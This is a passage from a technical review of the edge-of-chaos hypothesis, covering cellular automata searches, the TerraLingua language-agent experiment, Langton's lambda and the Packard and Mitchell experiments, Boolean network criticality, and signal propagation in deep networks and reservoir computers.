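The main experiments used Flow-Lenia, the 262,144 Life-like automata, and Particle Life++, in which a small neural network determines how particles attract and repel one another. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues tested three claims.

| Claim | Flow-Lenia | Life-like automata | Particle Life++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds rules that score higher than random ones | 9 of 10 runs | best rule scored above random rules | 7 of 7 groups |
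| More heterogeneous states have more varied futures | 10 of 10 runs | positive trend | no measurable link |
| Early disruption has a larger lasting effect in optimised worlds | 8 of 10 runs after 5,000 steps, 7 of 10 after 20,000 | not tested | 6 of 7 groups |

In Flow-Lenia, each of the ten searches tested 800 candidate rules on four fixed histories, with the same starting states and random numbers every time. The best candidate from each search was then compared with three random control rules, using the same starting states and time lag. It scored higher than the controls' median in nine of the ten searches (p = 0.011).

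These controls rule out differences in starting state, but not luck in selection. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues scored the winning rule on the same histories used to select it, and the controls were three random rules, not the best of 800. This matters because Flow-Lenia is very sensitive to chance. In a separate check, changing only the random numbers altered a world's path about as much as changing its rule. The researchers therefore do not claim that the result extends to new starting states or random numbers.

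The evidence from Life-like automata is better in this respect, because the top rule was tested on 32 new boards. In Particle Life++, the random controls were easy to beat, since most random networks soon bring the particles almost to rest. The search also needed a second term, which rewarded average heterogeneity, to steer it away from worlds where this happens.

**Varied futures.** To test the second claim, Akhtyrchenko and colleagues picked states of high and low heterogeneity from each optimised Flow-Lenia run. They continued each state three times with different random numbers and used CLIP to measure how far the resulting images diverged. The more heterogeneous states diverged more in all ten runs (p = 0.001). The states being compared came from the same run and followed the same rule, so differences between runs or rules can't explain the result. The automata are deterministic, so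 the researchers instead flipped 1% of the cells and counted how many cells later differed. In Particle Life++, the particles soon returned to the same attractor, whatever the heterogeneity.

**Lasting effects of disruption.** The third claim concerns frustration, which in physics means competing interactions that stop a system from settling into one overall arrangement. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues temporarily divided Flow-Lenia worlds into nine walled compartments, then removed the walls and compared the later images with those from undisturbed runs, subtracting the variation that chance alone produces. In Particle Life++, they shuffled four regions of the world instead of using walls.

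Akhtyrchenko and colleagues present this claim as established in their abstract, but their evidence does not confirm it. They had chosen 20,000 steps in advance as the decisive duration for Flow-Lenia, and seven of the ten results at that duration were positive. At least seven would be positive by chance about 17% of the time. The results after 5,000 steps (p = 0.055) and in Particle Life++ (p = 0.063) also miss the usual significance threshold, and the researchers call the evidence underpowered in their limitations section. They also tested a fourth claim, that the measure identifies the timescale on which stable roles are clearest, and the results did not support it.

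### TerraLingua: an observer outside the loop

*TerraLingua* (March 2026) also uses a neural network as an observer, but the network does not influence the world. Language-model agents move around a grid, gather food, reproduce and die after at most 100 steps. They can leave artefacts, short texts that other agents can read, edit or destroy. A separate language model reads the logs afterwards. The agents never see its judgments, so they cannot adapt their behaviour to score better.

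Three measures track the artefacts:

- **Novelty:** the observer compares each new artefact with all earlier ones in the run and gives it a score from 0 to 5, averaged over five readings.
- **Lineage depth:** the observer uses what the creator had seen and remembered to infer which earlier artefacts influenced the new one. Depth is the length of the longest chain of such links.
- **Complexity:** a combination of vocabulary, sentence structure, resistance to compression, and how unpredictable a language model finds the text.

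Each condition had five runs of up to 3,000 steps. "Highly novel" means a score above 4.2.

| Condition | Average duration (steps) | Highly novel artefacts | Complexity | Lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with scarce food | 1,671 | 0.21% | 0.68 | deepest, longest chain 175 on average |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 0.19% | 0.73 | intermediate |
| Abundant food and longer memory | 419 | 1.06% | 0.63 | fairly shallow, longest chain 102 on average |
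| Artefacts cost energy | short | 0.98% | 0.60 | intermediate |
| Agents cannot see artefacts | 2,251 | 0.12% | 0.60 | shallow |

Abundant food and costly artefacts gave about five times the baseline's share of highly novel artefacts, but the texts were less complex and the lineages shallower. *TerraLingua* attributes this to noisier production, as agents in these conditions wrote more unrelated texts and built less on earlier ones. The definition of novelty also contributes, because an artefact that improves an earlier one resembles it and so gets a low score. In the baseline, agents repeatedly extended notes about sharing energy into a protocol and then a detailed plan, but few of the individual steps were very novel.

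Differences in duration weaken this comparison. Longer runs leave more time for long chains. Relative to the run's duration, the longest chain had about one link every ten steps in the baseline but one every four with abundant food. Early artefacts also have few others to resemble, and they make up a larger share of a short run. The note "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 at step 0. Duration cannot fully explain novelty, however, since the agents told to be creative died out soonest and had no more highly novel artefacts than the baseline.

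### When a search exploits its measure

A search can go wrong because the scores are noisy or because the measure is flawed. When scores are noisy, the best of many candidates is likely to be one whose score was too high by chance. Even without noise, a world can score highly on a flawed measure without doing what the researcher hoped for.

Kumar and colleagues describe an extreme case of the second problem, in which the most flexible family of worlds would let the search set every pixel of a video directly. They call such a family useless for studying emergence. A search could produce a series of images with dissimilar CLIP embeddings without any underlying process. Kumar and colleagues prefer families with as little built-in information as possible, and they left neural cellular automata out of the search for open-endedness partly because they suspected they were too flexible.

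Held-out scores, such as those on the 32 new boards, protect against lucky results. They do not reveal a flaw in the measure, because a rule that exploits the formula will usually do so on new boards too. Finding such a flaw requires using a measure that the search did not use and deciding in advance which result would count against the search.

The search in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* favoured patterns that were stable, distinctive and rare according to an autoencoder's embeddings. Compared with a search for stability alone, it raised the variance of the embeddings by 0.91% and lowered the patterns' gzipped size, which the search did not use, by 1.06%. Lorantos and Spector, who ran the experiment, interpret the smaller size as a sign of more modular structure. They could have reported a larger size as greater complexity, so the check could hardly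 have counted against the method. They plan to apply evolutionary activity statistics and the MODES toolbox next.

There is little evidence on whether CLIP's novelty score and Multi-Scale Path Divergence agree. Both groups scored all 262,144 Life-like rules, but neither paper compares the two rankings. The Game of Life scored well with CLIP, but Akhtyrchenko and colleagues warn that it need not score highly on their measure when started from random boards. Their preliminary comparisons with neural-network scores were inconclusive. They also used CLIP to assess the later images in Flow-Lenia when testing their second and third claims, so those results still depend on how CLIP measures difference.

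## Evolving cellular automata and Boolean networks

Kumar and colleagues judged from pictures that their highest-scoring automata lay at the edge of chaos. Norman Packard had attempted a controlled test of the hypothesis in 1988, also scoring automata on a task. He used λ, a parameter Christopher Langton had devised to sort cellular automata, to locate them on the range from order to chaos.

### Langton's λ

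To calculate λ, choose one cell state as the "quiescent" state, usually 0. λ is the share of entries in the rule table that lead to any other state. Take rule 110:

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the eight entries in rule 110's table are 1, so λ = 5/8. Exchanging 0s and 1s in both the inputs and outputs turns rule 110 into rule 137, which has λ = 3/8 and behaves identically with the two states swapped. Every two-state rule with a given λ has such a partner at 1 − λ, so average behaviour must be symmetric about λ = 1/2.

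Langton drew two-dimensional automata at random for many values of λ, ran them from random starts and averaged the results. According to Mitchell and colleagues, he found that as λ rose from 0, typical behaviour changed from fixed points to short cycles, then to long-lived complex patterns, and finally to chaos. This corresponds roughly to Wolfram's classes in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The transients were longest around a critical value, λc, which depends on the number of states and the size of the neighbourhood.

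Langton also measured the entropy of single cells and the mutual information between pairs of cells. Mutual information is H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), the number of bits that one cell's state reveals about the other's. Three pairs of cells show how it differs from entropy:

| Pair of cells | Entropy of each cell (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| both always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| two independent coin tosses | 1 | 0 |
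| a coin toss and a cell that matches it nine times in ten | 1 | 0.53 |

Average entropy was low in the ordered range and high in the chaotic range. Mutual information was low at both ends and highest around the transition, where cells vary but still depend on one another. Langton inferred that automata near λc are the most likely to support complex computation, including universal computation (the ability to carry out any computation given a suitable starting row).

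The averages changed gradually, without the sharp jump of a true phase transition. William Wootters and Langton found a sharp jump in entropy at λ ≈ 0.27, but in a class of random automata with infinitely many states. None of these measurements tested how well an automaton performed a task, so they could not test the performance claim.

λ also says little about any single rule, because it counts the table's entries without regard to which neighbourhoods they belong to. All of these elementary rules have λ = 1/2:

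| Rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 204 | leaves every row unchanged |
| 170 | shifts the whole row by one cell |
| 232 | settles into fixed blocks |
| 54 | produces localised structures that travel and collide |
| 30 | looks random |

Langton claimed only that λ predicts behaviour well in large rule spaces, and the space of 256 elementary rules is very small. But Mitchell and colleagues note that the behaviour of rules with the same λ also varies widely in the larger space that Packard used.

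### Packard's experiment

Packard's automata were single rows of two-state cells, in which each cell's next state depended on its own current state and those of its three nearest neighbours on each side. Their task was to eventually turn every cell to 1 if the starting row contained more ones than zeros, and to 0 otherwise.

The task is hard because the majority is a property of the whole row, while each cell updates using only seven cells. Local voting does not solve it. Rule 232, the local majority rule, turns 01101000 into 01110000 and stays there, although the correct answer is all zeros. A program that read the row from one end to the other would need a counter whose size grows with the logarithm of the row's length.

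To locate the edge of chaos for these automata, Packard flipped cells in randomly drawn rules and measured how fast the differences spread. The average spreading rate was zero at very low and very high λ and greatest in between. It rose or fell in two critical regions, centred at roughly 0.23 and 0.83. (Exact symmetry would put the second at 0.77, so these values are approximate.)

He then evolved rules with a genetic algorithm, a program that applies variation and selection to a population of candidate solutions. The initial rules were spread evenly over all values of λ. Each rule's fitness was the average share of cells in the correct state at the end of a run. Each generation, the program removed the lowest-scoring rules and replaced them with mutated combinations of the others.

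After 100 generations, the rules in each run had gathered around one of the two critical regions. Packard concluded that evolution selects rules near the transition to chaos when the task requires complex computation. His result appeared to support both the performance claim and the settling claim.

### The 1993 repetition

Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield repeated the experiment five years later. They did not have all of Packard's settings, so they chose reasonable values for the missing ones.

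A neighbourhood of seven cells has 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so each rule is a string of 128 bits and there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Each of the 30 runs started with 100 rules, again spread evenly over λ. In every generation, the program tested each rule on 300 new starting rows of 149 cells joined in a ring. The share of ones in these rows varied evenly from none to all, and exactly half had a majority of ones. A rule ran for about 320 steps on average, and its fitness was the share of cells that were correct at the end. The program kept the best 50 rules unchanged and produced the other 50 through crossover, which exchanges parts of two parent strings, and an average of 3.8 mutations per string.

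| | Packard | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Values of λ where most rules gathered | about 0.23 and 0.83 | about 0.43 and 0.57 |
| Height of these peaks relative to the centre | about five times | about three times |
| Spread of the final rules | all values of λ | only the central values, from about 0.33 |
| Best fitness near the peaks | not reported | 0.93 to 0.95 |

No rule in the final populations of the 1993 experiment lay in either critical region. Fourteen runs ended at the lower peak and 16 at the upper one. Extending 16 of the runs to 300 generations did not improve the best fitness or noticeably move the peaks.

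#### Why good rules should lie near λ = 1/2

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the task itself determines where good rules lie, because it treats ones and zeros alike. A rule with λ below 1/2 maps most neighbourhoods to 0. On some rows with a majority of ones, it will therefore reduce the number of ones, and if that number falls below half, the row is likely to end as all zeros. A rule with λ above 1/2 makes the opposite mistake on some rows with a majority of zeros.

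In a row of cells set by coin tosses, all 128 neighbourhoods are equally common, so after one step the share of ones is about λ. A rule with λ = 0.23 would therefore reduce a bare majority of ones to about 23%, and would then have to recover the right answer from a row of mostly zeros.

The argument fits a rule that Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin designed in the 1970s for research on reliable computation. A cell in state 0 takes the majority value of itself, its left neighbour and the third cell to its left. A cell in state 1 does the same with the cells to its right. A 0 therefore becomes 1 only if both other cells are 1, which happens in 16 of its 64 possible neighbourhoods. A 1 stays 1 unless both other cells are 0, so it stays 1 in 48 of 64. In total, the rule outputs 1 for 64 of the 128 neighbourhoods, so λ is exactly 1/2.

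This rule had a fitness of about 0.98, higher than that of any evolved rule, although it misclassified about 30% of the rows that were almost evenly split. Its behaviour is orderly, even though its λ lies in the middle of the range where the average rule is chaotic.

#### Drift and the two peaks

The evolved rules might also have gathered near λ = 1/2 because most rules have values close to it. About 95% of the 2¹²⁸ rules have λ between 0.41 and 0.59, and fewer than one in a billion has λ of 0.23 or less. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ran the genetic algorithm with random survival instead of selection. Within ten generations, the population had largely drifted to λ = 1/2.

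With selection, the population reached the centre faster, and from about generation 35 it moved to one side or the other. This second movement occurred only with selection, so drift cannot explain it. Mitchell and colleagues traced it to a shortcut that evolved in every run. One type of rule turned most of the row to 0 but expanded any sufficiently large block of ones, and the other type did the reverse. A large block of ones is more likely in a row with many ones, so the shortcut usually gives the right answer. A rule that expands blocks of ones works better with a λ somewhat below 1/2, because it is then less likely to create such a block by mistake.

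The shortcut worked much less well on rings of 599 and 999 cells, because a longer ring is more likely to contain a large block by chance, whichever state is in the majority. One of the best evolved rules, which expanded blocks of zeros, misclassified almost all of the longer rings that had slightly more ones than zeros. The Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule did about as well as it had on shorter rings. The peaks at 0.43 and 0.57 therefore mark a compromise that was easy for the genetic algorithm to find, not the best values for the task.

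#### Explaining Packard's result

Mitchell and colleagues could not determine why Packard's rules had gathered elsewhere. They added a penalty for similar rules, as Packard had done, but the peaks stayed where they were, which ruled out that difference in method. They also tried a stricter fitness measure that neither experiment had used at first, giving credit only for rows in which every cell ended in the correct state. The rules again formed peaks on both sides of λ = 1/2.

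They then suggested several possible causes:

- Packard's program had a much higher mutation rate and regularly added new random rules at various values of λ, which may have kept the population from converging.
- His test rows may have been slightly unbalanced. If 51% of them have a majority of ones, a rule that always answers "all ones" scores a little over half. Early in a run, when all rules score about the same, such small differences decide which ones survive and favour extreme values of λ.
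- The two peaks may have come from the same shortcut as in 1993, with the extra randomness pushing them further from the centre.

Packard did not publish fitness values for different λ, so readers cannot tell whether the rules near the critical regions performed the task well.

The 1993 results removed the main experimental support for both claims in cellular automata. Together with the symmetry argument, they also refuted the strict version of the performance claim, that any rule capable of complex computation must have λ near λc. Mitchell and colleagues said they were not ruling out a link between computation and the transition to chaos, and noted that Crutchfield and Young had used statistical complexity to find one in continuous systems. Majority classification is a poor task for testing the general hypothesis, since its symmetry determines λ in advance.

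The experiment's findings about λ may not apply to the edge of chaos itself. λ indicates the typical behaviour of rules with the same number of ones, but an individual rule can behave very differently, as the Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule does. Behaviour that looks chaotic can also contain hidden structure. When James Hanson and Crutchfield filtered out the random-looking background of some automata, they found travelling particles like those of class 4. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider it possible for an automaton to look completely random while carrying out a universal computation.

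### A classification without λ

In *A Full Computation-relevant Topological Dynamics Classification of Elementary Cellular Automata*, Schüle and Stoop (2011) replaced λ with exact properties of each elementary rule. They counted two infinite rows as close if they agree over a long stretch around the centre. A rule is sensitive if every row has other rows arbitrarily close to it that eventually differ from it near the centre.

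A rule that is not sensitive has a "blocking word", a pattern containing some cells that nothing outside it can affect. Under rule 232, for example, two adjacent ones never change, because each cell takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours, and the two ones are always a majority. Schüle and Stoop proved that every non-sensitive elementary rule has a blocking word of at most four cells, which allowed them to check all 256 rules.

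Robert Devaney's standard definition of chaos requires sensitivity and two other properties. Rows near any given row must be able to evolve to near any other row, and there must be a repeating row arbitrarily close to every row. A sensitive elementary rule is chaotic exactly when every possible row has a predecessor, which is only possible if the rule table contains four ones and four zeros.

Reflecting a rule left to right or exchanging 0s and 1s gives an equivalent rule, which reduces the 256 rules to 88 groups. Counting the lists that Schüle and Stoop give produces these totals:

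| Category | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| not sensitive | 39 | 204, 232 |
| sensitive but not chaotic, and soon only shifting or repeating | 9 | 2, 10 |
| chaotic | 10 | 30, 90, 170 |
| "complex": sensitive, but neither chaotic nor soon shifting or repeating | 30 | 54, 110 |

Every chaotic elementary rule therefore has λ = 1/2, but many rules with λ = 1/2 are not chaotic. Rule 110 cannot be chaotic in this sense because its table has five ones out of eight entries. Matthew Cook proved that it is computationally universal. Schüle and Stoop conjecture that every universal elementary rule must be sensitive but not chaotic, and they call this middle ground the edge of chaos.

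This gives the performance claim limited support. The complex category contains about a third of the groups, including rules 22 and 126, which look random and usually count as class 3. Rule 170 is classified as chaotic although it only shifts the row. The conjecture may not hold for systems outside this family, since Schüle and Stoop cite one that is both universal and chaotic. Mitchell and colleagues had already questioned whether universality is the right ability to look for. An automaton may need a specially built starting row to show it, and a natural system is very unlikely to encounter one.

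### Boolean networks that keep old attractors and gain new ones

Random Boolean networks have a more informative counterpart to λ. The sensitivity S of a network is the average number of nodes that change at the next step if one node flips. (This is a number, unlike the yes-or-no sensitivity of an elementary rule.) If each node has K inputs on average, and each entry in its rule table is 1 with probability p, then

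S = 2Kp(1 − p).

A node feeds K others on average. When it flips, each of these changes only if the two relevant entries in its table differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One flip therefore changes an average of S = 2p(1 − p)K nodes at the next step. Small disturbances die out if S is below 1 and spread if it is above 1, so the network is critical at S = 1. This corresponds to K = 2 for unbiased rules (p = 1/2) and to K of about 3 for p = 0.8.

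Real gene networks appear to lie near this boundary. *Critical Dynamics in Genetic Regulatory Networks* (2008) found critical dynamics in Boolean models of five organisms, including the fruit fly, baker's yeast and *E. coli*. The actual rules were unknown for the three single-celled organisms, so their models used random rules that matched measured levels of gene activity. *Criticality distinguishes the ensemble of biological regulatory networks* (2018) examined 67 published models of regulatory circuits and found all of them near-critical, although gene models scored close to the minimum on Ω, the measure that gives higher scores for ever longer cycles. These findings are consistent with the settling claim but do not show how the networks became near-critical.

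Torres-Sosa, Huang and Aldana (2012), in *Criticality Is an Emergent Property of Genetic Networks that Exhibit Evolvability*, tested one explanation by experiment. They treated the attractors of a Boolean network as the stable states of a cell, such as its possible cell types. Each population started with about 1,000 networks of ten nodes. Three rules determined which networks survived and reproduced:

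1. After a mutation, a network had to keep all of its known attractors. A change of a single bit in one attractor eliminated it.
2. Every 2,000 generations, the program duplicated one gene in each network and mutated the copy. The network then had to gain at least one new attractor as well as keep the old ones.
3. When the population needed refilling, networks whose attractors contained a more even mix of 0s and 1s left more copies.

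The networks grew to as many as 100 nodes. Populations that started ordered, critical or chaotic all converged on an average S of about 1, mostly within the first 10,000 generations, and the differences between networks shrank. Torres-Sosa and colleagues obtained similar results in 30 further simulations. Without selection, the same mutations made the networks chaotic. This control makes the result more convincing than the clustering of automata near λ = 1/2, because it shows that selection counteracted the mutations' tendency to produce chaos.

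The experiment is direct evidence for one form of the settling claim, since populations approached the boundary from both sides. But the selection rules make that outcome less surprising. Earlier work by the same group had found that mutations rarely change the attractors of ordered networks but drastically change those of chaotic networks. Selecting for both preservation and novelty therefore favours networks between these extremes. Torres-Sosa and colleagues conclude that selection for evolvability is enough to produce critical networks, but leave open whether it is necessary.

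The role of the third rule is also unclear. *Structural determinants of criticality in biological networks* notes that the model needs it to produce non-trivial networks, because without it the added genes stay off in every attractor. Torres-Sosa and colleagues say that criticality does not depend on this rule, but in the run they report as evidence, they replaced it with one that favoured networks with S close to 1. That run shows that critical networks can have uninformative attractors, but not that the first two rules alone lead to criticality.

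Computing limits also made selection less strict. The program searched only a small part of each large network's states and tracked at most 500 attractors. A more thorough search later found many more, so some networks must have survived after losing attractors that the program had never found.

The evolved networks were more robust than criticality alone would explain. Torres-Sosa and colleagues deleted single genes from them and from random networks built to be critical (S = 1). The random networks tended to keep either all of their attractors or none, whereas the evolved networks usually kept all of them and always kept at least one. Since both kinds were critical, the difference must come from something else, such as the few highly connected genes that the evolved networks developed.

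*Evolving Always-Critical Networks* (2020) reviews experiments with other goals, in which Boolean networks evolved to perform a given task or reach a given state, and reports that the evolved networks were not necessarily critical. If the task never changes, an ordered network may well do better because it does not have to respond to new conditions. Selection for something else can also shift a network's dynamics as a side effect, for instance by changing the share of ones in its rule tables.

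### Evolving mutation rates and the evolutionary argument

Mutation also requires a balance. With too little, a population cannot produce anything new, and with too much, it loses what it has already evolved. Bedau and Seymour (1995), in *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*, and Bedau and Packard (2003), in *Evolution of evolvability via adaptation of mutation rates*, studied this balance in worlds where agents search a grid for a limited resource.

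Bedau and Packard tested the two claims separately. They first fixed the mutation rate at many values and measured genetic diversity, fitness and evolutionary activity. At low rates, diversity stayed steady for long periods and then changed suddenly. At high rates, it fluctuated noisily around a constant level. Adaptation worked best just below the transition between these two patterns. When they then let the mutation rate evolve, it moved towards the transition.

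These results resemble both halves of the edge-of-chaos hypothesis, but the order and disorder here are patterns in a population's diversity, and nobody has shown that they correspond to a Lyapunov exponent of zero or to S = 1. The settling result also doesn't hold in every system. In experiments with another kind of digital organism, evolving mutation rates ended far below the rate that gave the fastest adaptation, even under conditions meant to help them reach it. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less has an immediate advantage, even if it adapts more slowly in the long run.

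This conflict between immediate and long-term benefit strengthens Shalizi's objection to the evolutionary argument for the edge of chaos. He objects that natural selection rewards survival and reproduction rather than flexibility in general. The 1993 automata fit his view, since selection took them to where a shortcut for their particular task worked best. The Boolean networks of Torres-Sosa and colleagues became critical under a rule that rewarded new attractors whether or not they were useful. A defender of the argument can reply that environments keep changing, and that lineages unable to produce new forms eventually die out. That reply depends on how often environments change and how much flexibility reduces fitness in the meantime, and the experiment did not vary either factor.

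In *The Edge of Chaos*, Shalizi allows that organisms might still use the edge if its properties are special enough, even though the general argument fails. Whether they are depends on how well systems perform there, and he cites the 1993 repetition as a negative result. Later researchers could test this more directly with reservoir computers, which are fixed random networks whose distance from chaos an experimenter can set in advance.

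## Do fixed random networks compute best at the edge of chaos?

Making a random neural network's weights larger can move it from order to chaos without changing the task. Such networks are therefore better than evolved automata for testing whether systems compute best at the edge of chaos, because the automata's task largely determined where between order and chaos the good rules lay. Researchers have mostly studied deep networks before training, in which a signal passes once through a series of layers, and reservoir computers, in which it circulates through a single network whose connections never change.

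### How a difference travels through a deep network

In the simplest deep network, each neuron multiplies the outputs of all N neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds the products and applies an activation function φ to the sum z. Before training, the weights are random numbers with mean 0 and variance w/N. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole et al., 2016) analyses such networks using mean-field theory, which replaces every average over a layer's neurons with its expected value and is exact only for infinitely wide layers.

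Suppose two inputs produce slightly different sums in some layer. The size of the difference in the next layer follows in three steps:

1. If a neuron's sum differs by d, its output differs by about φ′(z)·d, where φ′(z) is the slope of the activation function at z.
2. Each neuron in the next layer adds up N of these differences, multiplied by independent random weights. The cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared difference is w times the average of φ′(z)²d².
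3. If the two inputs differ in direction but not in overall size, d is unrelated to z, and the two averages separate.

Each layer therefore multiplies the average squared difference by

χ = w · E[φ′(z)²],

where E is the average over the normal distribution that z follows in a very wide layer. Differences die out if χ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so the edge of chaos is at χ = 1. If layers take the place of time steps, the Lyapunov exponent is ½ ln χ.

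Small departures from χ = 1 add up over many layers:

| χ | Squared difference after 50 layers | Difference after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 times the original | 0.07 times |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 117 times | 11 times |

For the ReLU function, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, the slope is 1 for half of the sums and 0 for the rest, so χ = w/2 and the edge is at w = 2. For a curved function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which flattens out at −1 and 1, the slope depends on how large the sums typically are, so to calculate χ we must first find the variance of z that stays the same from layer to layer.

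### How deep a network can be and still learn

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the network's error. Gradients travel backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies their average squared size by roughly the same χ. The early layers of an ordered network therefore receive almost no gradient to learn from, while in a chaotic network the gradients become extremely large.

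In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) concluded that random networks are trainable precisely when information can travel through them. If each layer multiplies squared differences by a factor χ below 1, they fall to about 37% of their original size over 1/|ln χ| layers. This depth is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 for χ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as χ approaches 1. Arbitrarily deep networks are therefore trainable only if they start close enough to the edge of chaos.

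They also showed that dropout, a technique that silences random neurons during training, removes the critical point. With dropout, two passes of the same input differ whatever the weights. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) treats the link between signal propagation and training as a hypothesis, and its experiments led to a more precise limit on the trainable depth of such networks.

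These results support a weaker claim than the performance claim, namely that at χ = 1 information about the input reaches the last layer and training can begin. The layers may still do nothing useful with that information. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), a network preserves distances exactly only where it is linear, and a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one. A designer therefore has to give up some faithful transmission to gain nonlinearity.

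Most deep networks no longer need exact tuning because of two design features. Normalisation layers rescale signals to a standard mean and spread, which stops their overall size from vanishing or exploding. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so a difference between two inputs survives even if the layer itself would erase it. If each layer adds 2% to the squared difference, the squared difference grows only 2.7-fold over 50 layers. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017) extended the mean-field analysis to networks with skip connections.

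The starting point still matters for networks without these features. *Finite-width shift*, a recent paper, finds that the edge in a network of finite width lies at a larger weight variance than mean-field theory predicts. In a layer of N neurons, averages fluctuate around their expected values by a relative amount of order 1/√N, or roughly 10% for 100 neurons. These fluctuations make the typical signal smaller than the average one. For example, if layers alternately multiply a signal by 1.2 and 0.8, the average factor is 1, but only 36% of the signal remains after 50 layers. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how finite width affects pairs of inputs.

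### Mixing two activation functions

In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) moved a network across the edge of chaos by changing its activation functions. They permanently assigned each neuron one of two functions at random: Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)), with probability p, or tanh, with probability 1 − p. They set the weight variance so that extremely small signals kept their size. With this variance, slightly larger signals shrink with depth in an all-tanh network and grow in an all-Swish one.

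In the equation for the signal's variance, the leading correction is −2 for tanh and +3/16 for Swish. The two cancel when 2(1 − p) = 3p/16, which gives p = 32/35, or about 0.91. In simulated networks with 20 layers of 500 neurons, the Lyapunov exponent crossed zero at p of about 0.83 for inputs with a variance of 1, and at about 0.89 for inputs with a variance of 0.05. The smaller inputs were expected to give a closer match because the formula assumes very small inputs.

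Lesser and Chowdhury then trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. On both, an intermediate mixture gave the best test results. The best mixture for MNIST was close to the predicted edge, but the one for Fashion-MNIST was further away, even though a check on untrained networks had put the edge at about 0.8 for both.

This is weak evidence that the edge caused the improvement. The trained networks had only two hidden layers, and Lesser and Chowdhury argue that shallow networks gain little from tuning p because small errors have few layers in which to build up. Having two kinds of neuron could also help for reasons unrelated to the edge. A stronger test would keep the mixture fixed and move the network off the edge by changing the weight variance.

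Lesser and Chowdhury also trained a larger network, with four hidden layers, on clothing images, half of which had random labels. All mixtures eventually memorised the wrong labels. Networks near the critical mixture reached their best test accuracy sooner than mostly Swish networks and kept it longer than mostly tanh ones. They attribute this to the neurons no longer being interchangeable, which is a result of mixing neuron types and not of being near the edge of chaos.

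### Reservoir computers and two kinds of stability

A reservoir computer consists of a random recurrent network, in which signals can return to the nodes they came from, and a readout that combines the nodes' outputs into an answer. Only the readout learns, usually by linear regression. A common version updates its state x from the input u by

xₜ = tanh(ρWxₜ₋₁ + εVuₜ₋₁),

where W and V are fixed random matrices, ρ sets the strength of the internal connections and ε the strength of the input. Raising ρ lengthens the network's memory and eventually makes it unstable. Since training leaves W alone, the experimenter knows where the network lies while it performs the task.

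But the distance to chaos has two meanings for such a network. One is about whether a small disturbance grows when the network runs without input, and the other is about whether two copies in different states move apart when given the same input. A network that is chaotic without input can be stable while a signal drives it. A single node that follows x → tanh(1.5x + input) illustrates the effect of input. Without it, a small difference near x = 0 grows by half at each step. If a strong input holds x near 0.9, the slope is 1.5 × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.29, so the difference shrinks to less than a third of its size at each step.

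In *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers*, Carroll (2019) points out that the original idea concerned systems without input, which makes "edge of chaos" ambiguous for a reservoir. He measures stability under input because the input affects how stable the reservoir is. In one of his later experiments, the same reservoir became unstable at a lower setting with one input than with another.

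Other researchers measure stability without input. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a trainable memory. The experimenters had the network process a text, such as a film review, then replaced the input with zeros and checked whether a small disturbance grew. A network that counts as chaotic in this test might be stable while it processes text, so two studies could place the same network on opposite sides of the edge without contradicting each other.

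### The 2004 result

An influential early test by Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, supported the edge-of-chaos hypothesis. They fed a changing input signal into random networks of threshold gates, simple units that switch on when their weighted input is high enough. They calculated where the boundary between order and chaos lies for different distributions of connections, and found that only networks near it could perform complex computations on time series.

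In a companion paper, Bertschinger, Natschläger and Legenstein (2004) proposed a complexity measure that peaks near the edge of chaos and predicts well what a network can compute. Unlike Packard's experiment with evolving automata, the two studies linked performance directly to the networks' dynamics. But both used threshold gates, so they could not show whether the result holds for other kinds of node.

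### Carroll's counterexamples

Carroll tested other types of node. His standard task uses the Lorenz system, three equations for variables x, y and z that produce chaotic motion. The reservoir receives x, and the readout has to produce z. The error is the standard deviation of the readout's mistakes divided by the standard deviation of z, so it is 0 for a perfect readout and 1 for one that always guesses the average of z.

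In the 2019 paper on mutual information, Carroll simulated reservoirs of 100 nodes, using four node types and 6,000 random settings for each. For two tanh-based types, the smallest errors occurred near the point of instability. For the other two, they occurred further away, and whether that still counts as the edge depends on how broadly one defines it. Some of the largest errors also occurred near the edge. Carroll concluded that for some node types, being near the edge is necessary for the best performance but does not guarantee it. He suggests that the usual advice to operate near the edge reflects the popularity of tanh nodes, whose signals clearly become more complex towards it.

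#### Why a longer memory can hurt

His explanation, in *Dimension of Reservoir Computers* (2019), is that a reservoir close to the edge can add complexity that the input lacks. He measures this with the Kaplan–Yorke dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions a chaotic signal fills. It equals the number of Lyapunov exponents that can be added, from the largest down, before the total turns negative, plus the last non-negative total divided by the size of the next exponent.

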